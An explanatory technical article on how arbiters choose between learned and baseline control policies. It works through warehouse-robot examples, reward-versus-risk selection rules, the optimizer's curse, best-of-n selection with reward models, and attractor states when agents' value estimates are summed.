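# How an arbiter chooses between learned and baseline policies, and the safety and accountability problems this creates

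## What an arbiter is and the terms needed to follow it

An arbiter is the component of an automated system that decides which of several proposed actions the system carries out. A system needs one as soon as it contains more than one decision-maker. Usually these are one or more learned controllers, which perform well but whose behaviour comes from training and is hard to check, and an older or simpler controller that engineers understand. Aviation had a version of this arrangement without machine learning. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the flight software of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. Engineers hope to get the performance of the new controller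 and the safety of the old one, and whether they get both depends largely on the arbiter.

Rodney Brooks brought the idea into robotics with *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), which stacked simple controllers in layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the one above heads for distant places. All of them run at once. A higher layer takes over by suppressing a lower layer's signals and substituting its own, and when it produces nothing in time, the lower layer's output goes through. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) used training to divide the work among several networks, each of which learns to handle some of the cases. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) described the Simplex architecture, which *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*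 (Crenshaw, 2008) summarizes as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) had already used the name Simplex for a way of replacing control software in a running plant. Simplex lets the simple controller take over from the sophisticated one, whereas the sophisticated layers in Brooks's robot can override the simple ones, including collision avoidance.

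### States, policies, rewards

Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins between shelves on a floor where people also walk. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and load, where the people are, and which way they are heading. Real sensors measure only part of this. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, from a wheel command for the next tenth of a second to "take the left aisle". A *policy* is a rule that maps the state to an action. It can be a neural network with millions of parameters, or twenty lines of code that stop the robot when something comes within two metres. A *baseline policy* is a simple, well-understood policy that engineers keep available as the trusted alternative. A *candidate* is any policy whose action the arbiter may select or, loosely, the action itself.

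The learned policies relevant here come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more *reward*. The reward is a number that scores each step, using a formula that someone has to write. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) trained simulated agents to find food while a predator hunts them. Reaching the food adds 10 to the reward. Every step subtracts 0.01, a collision subtracts 10, and each step spent within 2.5 units of the predator subtracts 25, with smaller graded penalties for coming near the predator or an obstacle. By choosing these numbers, the designer also decided that one collision roughly cancels one meal.

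A policy trained to maximize only the next reward would never walk fifty steps to the food. Training therefore adds up future rewards too, but multiplies each one by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Staples uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.6 of its original value, and one 250 steps away, close to the time limit of an episode, for about 0.08. An agent 50 steps from the food, with a clear path and no predator nearby, can expect a total of roughly 5.6, because the reward of 10 for the food shrinks to 6.05 and the steps on the way subtract another 0.4.

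A *value estimate*, or Q-value, is a prediction of that total for a given action in a given state:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and from then on follows policy $\pi$. The superscript is easy to skip over. A Q-value presupposes that one particular policy goes on choosing the actions, and under an arbiter a different policy may well get the next turn.

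Now the formal setting. There are $n$ policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. In state $s$ each proposes an action $a_i = \pi_i(s)$, often with a score attached, and the arbiter is a function that turns the state and the proposals into one executed action:

$$a = f(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

An *override* of an agent occurs when the executed action differs from the one that agent proposed. The policies and arbiter together form one composite policy, $f(s, \pi_1(s), \dots, \pi_n(s))$, which is what runs in the warehouse. Testing each $\pi_i$ alone, however thoroughly, does not test this composite.

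### Four things an arbiter can do with proposals

The simplest design selects one proposal and drops the rest. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) demonstrates it on the arcade game Pac-Man. One component flees the ghosts, another chases them, a third goes for the nearest dot and a fourth heads for a part of the maze with more dots. Each component tests whether it applies in the current situation. The arbiter discards those that don't apply, ranks the others by a scheme such as fixed priority or cost, and selects the highest-ranked one whose command passes a check.

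Fixed priorities avoid two problems that O'Reilly (2005) warns about in *Control Arbitration*, a set of teaching slides on robot control. When priorities change at run time, it is hard to tell from the code what the robot will do, and the ordering can become circular. Selection by score is more common when learned components are involved, and a score can itself be a mixture. The arbiter in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) scores each available action by weighting and adding a value from a goal-directed controller and a habit strength from a habitual one. It gives habit more weight when the agent's simulated psychological state is poor, and executes the action with the highest total. This is still selection, because the arbiter mixes only the scores and executes one of the available actions.

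Blending mixes the actions themselves. In Staples's agent four local controllers (*stabilize*, *avoid*, *approach* and *explore*) each propose a thrust and a turn rate, along with a priority $p_j$. The arbiter converts the priorities into positive weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}, \qquad a = \sum_j \alpha_j a_j$$

A learned arbiter that assigns weights to experts or picks one of them is called a *gate*. Blending actions can produce one that no candidate policy would select. If one policy steers left of a pallet and another steers right of it, the average hits the pallet. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) reports that, for robot commands, a weighted average of candidate actions consistently did worse than the single highest-scoring candidate. This is partly because rotations do not average the way ordinary numbers do, and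 partly because averaging turns several coherent plans into an incoherent one, as in the pallet example.

Staples's own results roughly agree. The arbiter was designed to blend controllers, but by the end of training it had nearly become a selector. The training objective penalised spread-out weights, and the entropy of the weights (a measure of how evenly they spread, at most about 1.39 for four controllers) fell to 0.046, which corresponds to one controller holding roughly 99 percent of the weight.

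A *safety filter* needs only one proposed action. It passes the action if it judges it safe and replaces it otherwise, without judging how good the action is in other respects. Sha's example is an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after major surgery. The drug can be lethal and a patient can't be verified the way a program can, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient requests. For controllers, Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command. Filters are also easy to combine with the other designs. For example, the Pac-Man arbiter is a selector that uses a filter to check commands. If no command passes, a last-resort behaviour (stay in place) runs without any check.

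The fourth design is a vote. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) describes game-playing programs made of several "voices", each of which analyses the game and returns an opinion on the next move. Under one rule the arbiter takes the opinion with the highest value, and under another, called Diplomatic, it takes the move with the most votes. Votes are easy to count here because the moves come from a short list, whereas two policies that output steering angles will rarely produce exactly the same number. The program has 40 milliseconds per move, so four voices sharing that time equally get 10 each. A variant gives every voice the full 40 milliseconds and skips moves until all of them have finished.

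Voting has an older use in reliability engineering, where copies of the same program run on several computers and the majority output wins. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug that all the copies share. Sha and colleagues also describe an "upgrade paradox". An improved version of the program has no effect if it runs on a minority of the computers, because the others outvote it, but if it runs on a majority, any bug in it brings the system down. The warehouse robot would have a similar problem if it used a majority vote among two learned policies and one baseline. The learned policies would outvote the baseline whenever they agreed, and they may agree on a mistake.

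### One step, or a stretch of time

An arbiter can choose again at every step, or it can leave one component in control for a while. *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (2017) describes the first kind. A planner and a habitual controller both produce an action at each step and an arbitrator picks between them, except in the first two steps of every episode, when the habitual controller always acts. Spieker and colleagues describe the second kind for automated driving. Their components stand for whole manoeuvres of about 5 to 20 seconds, such as changing lanes or crossing an intersection. Each component has one condition for starting and another for continuing. A lane change may start if there is a legal lane to the left with enough room, and may continue as long as the car is still changing lanes and the target lane stays clear.

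A separate continuing condition is meant to keep the arbiter from switching back and forth between policies. O'Reilly's slides list this fault under debugging as "thrashing" and describe the remedy in Brooks-style robots. Once a high-priority message has gone through a node, the node blocks lower-priority messages until a timer runs out, and the engineers tune the timer by experiment. The *dwell time* is the minimum time a policy stays in control before the arbiter may switch again. An arbiter with a dwell time must remember which policy is in control and since when, so $f$ takes this information as another input.

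In Sha and colleagues' scheme for three redundant computers, control changes hands even less readily. One computer runs the plant as leader until a majority removes it. The other two monitor the leader and vote only on whether it has broken the agreed requirements, not on its individual actions. This also avoids the upgrade paradox, because a single improved computer can lead without having to match the others' outputs.

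### Neighbours of arbitration

Machine-learning practitioners often train an ensemble of models on the same task and average their outputs, which can be the same arithmetic an arbiter uses to blend policies. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, such as the distance to the nearest person, and averaging helps because their errors partly cancel, whereas an arbiter's candidates are alternative actions. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto compare a plain average of all predictors with a mixture of experts, in which a gate uses the input to set the probability of using each expert. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to move a simulated robot arm carrying payloads of different masses. They gave the gate the payload's identity but not its mass. The system learned faster than a single network, and it ended up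 using different experts for payloads in different weight classes, where averaging the light-load and heavy-load experts would have given an output suited to neither load.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from arbitration. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal or a skill, such as "go to the loading dock", and a lower-level policy works out the movements. Staples distinguishes modular control from this tradition because modular control does not learn a hierarchy of abstract skills. The levels of a hierarchy make different kinds of decisions, whereas an arbiter's candidates propose competing actions for the same decision. Still, a learned arbiter that hands over control for ten seconds at a time is mathematically very close to a high-level policy choosing among skills. The arbiters of interest here differ mostly in where their parts come from. The candidates may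 have different training, makers and objectives, and at least one of them is included because people trust it.

The last related technique, the "mixture of experts" layer, shares its name with the 1991 work. Many large language models contain these layers, in which a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of the layer's sub-networks, called experts. The experts exchange intermediate numbers inside one model. None of them proposes an action that could be executed or checked on its own, and none is a trusted baseline. By contrast, a coordinator that chooses between complete actions drafted by several language-model agents is an arbiter in the full sense.

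### Three proposals in a warehouse

Suppose the robot is delivering a bin and reaches a crossing of two aisles. Two learned policies, A and B, and the baseline policy each propose a way across. For each proposal, the arbiter has a predicted reward that excludes collisions and a separate predicted probability of a collision. The figures in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Collision probability | One collision in |
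|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy A | 10 | 0.02 | 50 crossings |
| Learned policy B | 8 | 0.004 | 250 crossings |
| Baseline | 5 | 0.0005 | 2,000 crossings |

A is predicted to earn twice the baseline's reward at forty times its risk. B is predicted to earn a fifth less reward than A and to be one-fifth as likely to hit something. All six predictions come from models, which can be wrong, and the arbiter has to choose before anyone knows whether the predictions are right.

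## Choosing by predicted reward and predicted risk

The arbiter at the warehouse crossing has six predictions and needs a rule for choosing one candidate based on them. We assume it makes all six with its own models, so every candidate is on the same scale. Scores supplied by the agents themselves might not be. $R_i$ is the predicted reward of candidate $i$, and $p_i$ is its predicted collision probability.

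### Three rules for the warehouse robot

The weighted rule charges each candidate for its risk and picks the highest total:

$$\arg\max_i \; (R_i - \lambda p_i)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the price of one collision in units of reward. The threshold rule drops every candidate whose risk exceeds a limit $p_{\max}$ and picks the highest reward among the rest:

$$\arg\max_{i \,:\, p_i \le p_{\max}} R_i$$

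The safety-first rule picks the lowest risk and uses reward only to break ties. Predicted risks almost never tie exactly, so in practice the rule needs a tolerance $\tau$ within which it treats two risks as equal. With $p_{\min}$ as the lowest predicted risk among the candidates, it becomes

$$\arg\max_{i \,:\, p_i \le p_{\min} + \tau} R_i$$

Any of these rules can pick any of the robot's three candidates, depending on one number that an engineer has to set.

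| Rule | Picks A | Picks B | Picks the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | $\lambda$ below 125 | $\lambda$ from 125 to about 857 | $\lambda$ above about 857 |
| Threshold | limit of 0.02 or more | limit from 0.004 up to 0.02 | limit from 0.0005 up to 0.004 |
| Safety first | tolerance of 0.0195 or more | tolerance from 0.0035 up to 0.0195 | tolerance below 0.0035 |

A threshold of 0.01, for example, rules out A and picks B. The weighted rule's choice changes at the values of $\lambda$ where neighbouring options tie. A has 2 more units of reward than B and 0.016 more collision probability, so they tie when $0.016\lambda = 2$, at $\lambda = 125$. B has 3 more units than the baseline and 0.0035 more collision probability, so they tie at about $\lambda = 857$. Staples's simulated agent lost 10 units per collision. With $\lambda = 10$, the robot would choose A, which scores 9.8 against 7.96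 for B.

Under the weighted rule, a large enough reward can outweigh any risk. At $\lambda = 500$, B wins with a score of 6. A fourth candidate that hits something once in ten crossings would beat B if its predicted reward exceeded 56. A faulty reward predictor could easily output a value that high, even though no sensible crossing is worth that much.

The threshold rule blocks that trade, but it ignores all differences in risk below the limit. With a limit of 0.01, a candidate with reward 8.1 and risk 0.0099 beats B, which has reward 8 and risk 0.004, so the robot more than doubles its risk for about one percent more reward. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so risk can add up over many decisions. If collisions at different crossings are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 100 crossings is 33 percent for B and about 5 percent for the baseline.

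*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gives a small example in which putting safety first changes the agent's route. A simulated agent has to reach the right-hand side of a grid, and a fifth of its moves slip sideways. One route always gets the agent across but passes through a restricted cell, where with probability 0.2 the agent stays for two steps in a row and breaks the safety rule. The other route runs between traps and never breaks the rule, but the agent gets stuck for good with probability 0.36. An agent that maximizes the chance of meeting both goals goes through the restricted cell, because it meets both with probability 0.8 on that route and 0.64 on the other. A safety-first agent goes between the traps, accepting the higher chance of failing its task in order to avoid every violation. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends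 on what the safety rule protects.

Bozkurt and colleagues also had to deal with ties. Their algorithm learns separate value estimates for safety, the task and reward. It keeps all actions whose safety estimates are within a tolerance of the best, filters those by their task estimates in the same way, then compares rewards. The tolerance starts at 0.5 and shrinks to 0.05 as the estimates improve. Putting safety first with a tolerance amounts to a threshold rule whose limit moves with the safest candidate. Unlike a fixed limit, it always leaves at least one candidate.

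### When no candidate passes

Suppose a forklift comes round the corner and the predicted collision probabilities rise to 0.3 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.06 for the baseline. All three exceed the fixed limit of 0.01, so the threshold rule can't select any of them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, fill the gap with a least-risk fallback. If no action is within the limit, their controller executes the one with the lowest predicted risk and ignores reward:

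$$\arg\min_i \; p_i$$

The warehouse robot would follow the baseline, at a risk of 6 percent. The fallback ensures that the arbiter always has an action to choose, but that action may be unsafe. The arbiter can also choose only from the actions proposed to it, so it couldn't choose braking unless braking was among them, even if braking would have cut the risk to 0.1 percent.

The controller uses a short window of recent observations and actions to predict the near-term risk of each available action. It then applies the threshold rule, discarding actions whose predicted risk exceeds the limit and taking the remaining action with the highest estimated value. During training it also applies the weighted rule, subtracting $\lambda$ times the predicted risk from the reward.

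In one set of tests, the controller chose a simulated insulin dose every three minutes without knowing when the patient had eaten. Liu and colleagues trained it for a month of simulated time, then evaluated it over 14 days on 10 virtual patients, with a risk limit of 0.25. It kept adults' blood glucose in the target range 82.0 percent of the time, against 80.4 percent for a classical feedback controller and 77.3 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. For adolescents, the figures were 71.6, 66.6 and 65.7 percent. The standard deviations run from 12 to 21 points, so the 1.6-point lead over classical control in adults is weak evidence of an advantage. Adults spent the least time with dangerously low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) under PPO, at 2.2 percent, compared with 4.2 percent under Liu and colleagues' controller and 9.7 percent under classical control.

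The other tests used Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot earns reward for a navigation task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. On the goal-reaching task, the controller's average cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, and its average reward was 5.4, compared with 11.4. Two methods with explicit safety constraints had lower costs, 26 and 6, but their average reward was slightly negative, which suggests that they avoided hazards mostly by not doing the task.

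Liu and colleagues varied the history window, the risk limit and the number of value estimators, but they never removed or replaced the fallback, so these experiments don't isolate its effect. The insulin controller also had hard-coded shields that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. Still, the fallback may have contributed much to the results, because predicted risk exceeded the limit in 47.6 percent of steps in the insulin test. The comparison with what happened next suggests that this is the risk of the actions the controller executed. If so, the controller found no acceptable action almost half the time. When it runs that often, the fallback is a second policy that chooses actions without considering the task.

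In 98 percent of steps, the predicted risk fell on the same side of the limit as the risk computed afterwards. Both risks come from the same formula, applied to predicted glucose in one case and actual glucose in the other. The test therefore shows that the controller forecast glucose well over one step, but not whether the formula captures medical danger.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

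The rules so far treat the predictions as accurate. Even if the predictor is right on average, the highest prediction tends to be too high, because choosing it favours options with large positive errors as well as good options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

For two equally good candidates the size of the effect follows in a few lines. Let the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The arbiter picks the larger, and

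$$\max(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}$$

The first term averages zero. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so its absolute value averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Half of that is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. The excess grows with the number of candidates, but at a decreasing rate.

| Equally good candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
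|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the winner's estimate, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

This bias can arise without normally distributed errors, which are assumed here only for convenience. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the best estimate is at least as favourable as the best of the average estimates, and links it to overfitting in machine learning. The disappointment shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper replaced some of its simulated numbers but kept this finding.

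If all the learned policies are equally good, the arbiter loses nothing by picking the one with the highest prediction. It can lose when it compares that policy with a baseline whose value engineers know well. Suppose the baseline is worth 5.5, each learned policy is worth 5, and the predictions for the learned policies have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one learned policy, the arbiter wrongly prefers it 31 percent of the time. With five, at least one looks better than the baseline 84 percent of the time, so the arbiter is much less likely to choose the baseline, even if no agent overstates anything.

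Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which mixes each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If candidates of this kind are worth $\mu$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, and the estimate $R_i$ has error $\sigma_i$, the corrected value is

$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(R_i - \mu)$$

Noisier estimates move further towards the average. Take $\mu = 6$ and $s = 2$ for the warehouse, and suppose the reward prediction has an error of 3 for A and 0.5 for B. Then A's 10 shrinks to about 7.2 and B's 8 only to about 7.9, so B now has the higher predicted reward as well as the lower risk. However, this correction requires knowing $\mu$, $s$ and the errors, which are hardest to estimate for a new learned policy. There is also no single best correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose between options tested in randomized experiments, finds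 that the right method depends on whether the aim is to choose well or to estimate the winner's value accurately.

Some arbiters use scores that tend to overestimate the value of each action, even before they pick the highest. The controller of Liu and colleagues trains five value estimators and scores each action by mixing the highest and lowest estimates, with the predicted risk $p$ as the weight on the lowest. This lowers the scores of riskier actions relative to safer ones, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a conservative adjustment. But the controller only admits actions with $p$ of at most 0.25, so the highest estimate gets at least three quarters of the weight. If the five errors were independent and normal, the mixture would on average overrate an action by $(1 - 2p) \times 1.16$ standard deviations, which is 0.58 at the limit and more for safer actions.

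Safety checks suffer from selection too. Suppose a check misses 1 percent of unsafe actions and 20 unsafe candidates reach it along with one safe baseline. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Unsafe actions often have higher predicted reward, as A does because it crosses faster. If the check misses an unsafe action, the threshold rule will therefore usually choose it over the baseline. With 20 unsafe candidates and independent misses, a check that is 99 percent reliable can let the system act unsafely in nearly one decision in five. If the misses coincide completely because the candidates are near-copies of one another, the figure stays at 1 percent, but in those cases all 20 get through together.

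### Picking the best of n answers

The largest experiments on selection error come from language models. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to the same question, where *n* can be in the hundreds. A *reward model* (a network trained to predict how good an answer is) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is the weighted rule with $\lambda = 0$.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, changes as *n* grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at *n* = 512, even though the reward model's score for the selected answer cannot fall as the pool gets larger. In one case, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was a long step-by-step solution that had misread the question.

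The curse alone doesn't explain this decline. With independent errors of equal size, a larger pool makes the winner more overrated, but its true quality doesn't fall. For quality to fall, the errors must be concentrated among the answers with the highest scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-*n* can get worse beyond a critical *n* even when the reward model's average error is small. For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.0025, a typical error of 0.05. The model could still score a worthless answer 1 if that answer comes up only once in 400 samples. A single sample will almost never be that answer, but a pool of 512 contains it 72 percent of the time, and then it can win.

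Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, as *n* grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or reverses direction once. It therefore has at most one peak, whose location depends on where the reward model goes wrong. In one of their experiments, the scores were accurate except for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. The highest-scoring of *n* answers lands in that top 5 percent with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40 percent for *n* = 10 and 92 percent for *n* = 50. From about *n* = 50, a gentler selection method gave roughly 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-*n*.

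That gentler method, soft best-of-*n*, draws an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer has the same chance, and at very large $\lambda$ the highest-scoring one is always chosen. Khalaf and colleagues also provide HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the best $\lambda$, or the best *n* for the ordinary method. It needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. When the reward model's scores consistently disagreed with true quality, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means not selecting by score at all.

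Other remedies make the scores pessimistic. Huang and colleagues accept and reject answers at random in a way that keeps the selected answers statistically close to the model's usual output. They prove that performance then doesn't degrade however large *n* becomes. Yu and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, consider the method too cautious in practice, because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including the unusually good ones. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score instead:

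$$\text{score} = \hat{r} - \lambda \alpha$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar the answer is. A second network is trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and $\alpha$ is computed from its error on the new answer. The formula is the weighted rule again, with unfamiliarity in place of collision probability. The second network was trained only on GSM8K questions, then tested on two harder sets as well. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at *n* = 512, in percent.

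| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helps in every case, but accuracy can still decline as *n* grows. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with *n*, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. Accuracy is not very sensitive to the penalty's strength. In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy at *n* = 512 was 80 to 81 percent when the penalty made up 60 to 100 percent of the score, and 71 percent without it.

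On both harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking answer. This reflects badly on the reward model and shows that the penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer looks. The verbose wrong answer dropped from 1st place to 996th at least partly because it lacked the required format, and a correct answer in an odd format would probably drop too. A robot arbiter with this kind of penalty would mark down any manoeuvre unlike those in its training data, including a hard swerve in a rare emergency that requires it.

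## Combining the agents' own value estimates

In the warehouse examples so far, the arbiter has predicted every outcome with its own models. It can instead leave prediction to the agents. Each agent then learns to estimate how well every available action serves its own goal, and the arbiter only combines these estimates.

Splitting the work this way can make learning much easier. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a simulated bunny that must find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 cells, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. An agent that only looks for food can ignore the wolf, so it faces 25² = 625 states. The same number applies to an agent that only avoids the wolf, since it can ignore the food.

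### Adding and comparing

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described the simplest way to put the pieces back together. Each agent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. In every state it sends the arbiter a Q-value for each available action, and the arbiter takes the action with the largest sum:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a person, and a delivery agent and an avoidance agent report these (invented) values:

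| Action | Delivery agent | Avoidance agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Slow down | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Stop | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the agents could name only their favourite actions, the arbiter would have to choose between keeping speed and stopping. With their full lists of value estimates, it can find a compromise that the delivery agent rates 2 points below its favourite and the avoidance agent rates 1 point below its own.

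Other arbiters compare the values instead of adding them. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two such rules. Top-Q takes the preferred action of the agent that reports the highest single value, so here the robot keeps its speed. W-learning takes the preferred action of the agent that would lose the most value if overruled. The delivery agent would lose 6 if the robot stopped and the avoidance agent would lose 12 if it kept its speed, so the robot stops. Top-Q is a poor choice for safety because an agent whose rewards are all penalties can never report a value above zero, so Top-Q ignores it whenever another agent reports a positive value.

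Adding has a better justification than either comparison. If the robot's overall reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, and all the Q-values refer to the same future policy $\pi$, then the expected totals add up too:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The second condition is the one that usually fails.

### Why the sum can be too high

Most agents of this kind use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. "Best" here means best for the agent's own goal. With $s'$ as the next state,

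$$Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')\right]$$

Under an arbiter, the agent may not get to choose that next action. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an arbiter adds such estimates anyway. Writing $r$ for the sum of the agents' rewards, they get

$$\sum_j Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')\Big]$$

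The middle expression uses each agent's own preferred next action, while the right-hand expression uses a single action for all of them. The two are equal if the agents agree on the best next action. If they disagree, the middle expression is too high, because each Q-value correctly describes a future in which its own agent is in control, and those futures can't all happen. More training data would not fix this error, though it would help with the noisy predictions behind the optimizer's curse.

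The simplest example has three actions: wait, take goal 1 or take goal 2. One agent gets a reward of 1 for goal 1, the other gets a reward of 1 for goal 2, and taking either goal ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. Taking either goal scores 1 in total. Waiting scores 1.8, or 0.9 from each agent, because each agent's estimate is calculated as if the robot will take that agent's goal on the next step. The arbiter picks the action with the highest total, so it waits. The totals are the same on every later step, so it waits forever. Waiting is actually worth at most 0.9, because the robot can take only one goal.

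Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. Formally, it is a state where staying put would beat every available action:

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a)$$

A tie doesn't cause this problem, so random tie-breaking doesn't help, although the problem resembles the old puzzle of the donkey that starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty. If goal 1 gave a reward of 3 and goal 2 a reward of 1, then at a discount of 0.9 waiting would score 3.6 and choosing goal 1 only 3. Waiting scores higher until the larger reward is at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the smaller one, which is 9 times at a discount of 0.9 and 99 times at the 0.99 that Staples used.

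Robots without a "wait" action can get stuck too. Suppose a robot in a maze has a wall to the south and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other directions. It can't move diagonally, and bumping into the wall carries no penalty. If it bumps into the wall, it could still reach any of the fruits on its third move, so each fruit agent's estimate is 0.9² = 0.81 and the total is 2.43. If it moves toward one fruit, it can reach that fruit on its second move, worth 0.9, but either of the others only on its fourth, worth 0.729 each. That total is 2.36, so the robot walks into the wall indefinitely.

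The first version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues includes an example in which the agent cannot stand still. The agent is in a 2 × 2 block of empty cells surrounded by eight fruits, two of them within reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating one of those two scores 6.21 and moving to another empty cell scores 6.50, so the agent keeps moving around the block and never eats.

One remedy is to make the agents short-sighted. Laroche and colleagues prove that a deterministic task has no attractors if the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four possible moves, the limit is one third. At that discount, a fruit on the tenth move counts for about 1/20,000 as much as a fruit on the first. Attractors also can't occur if no action is worse for any agent than wasting a turn. This condition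 holds for some scheduling problems, in which each agent tracks the progress of one job, but not for navigation, where approaching one goal often means moving away from another.

### What each agent assumes about the next step

Another remedy is to change the assumption about who acts next. Laroche and colleagues call the assumption behind the attractors *egocentric* planning, because each agent's estimate treats that agent as being in control from the next step on. *Agnostic* planning treats all next actions as equally likely, and *empathic* planning uses the action the arbiter will actually choose, written $f(s')$ here. The three differ only in the term for the future:

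$$\gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a'), \qquad \frac{\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{a'} Q_j(s',a'), \qquad \gamma\, Q_j(s', f(s'))$$

In the two-goal example, each agent's value for waiting under agnostic planning is the solution of $q = 0.9\,(q + 1 + 0)/3$, which is about 0.43, so waiting scores about 0.86 in total. Under empathic planning, if the arbiter would take goal 1 next, the first agent reports 0.9 for waiting and the second reports 0, for a total of 0.9. Taking a goal scores 1, so the robot takes a goal under either method.

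Neither agnostic nor empathic planning creates attractors, because all the agents assume the same future and their values add up properly. Agnostic planning, however, assumes that future moves are random. An agent that plans this way would not cross a bridge, because moving at random would probably make it fall off. Empathic planning assumes the future that will actually occur, and if every agent sees the full state, the system converges to the best policy for the task as a whole. Similarly, Russell and Zimdars had already reported that agents reach the global optimum when they learn with Sarsa, which uses the next action actually taken instead of the best one, but not when they use Q-learning.

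The guarantee no longer holds when each agent sees only part of the state, because an agent that sees a single fruit can't work out what the arbiter will do about the others. Agents usually do see only part of the state, since ignoring most of it makes learning easier.

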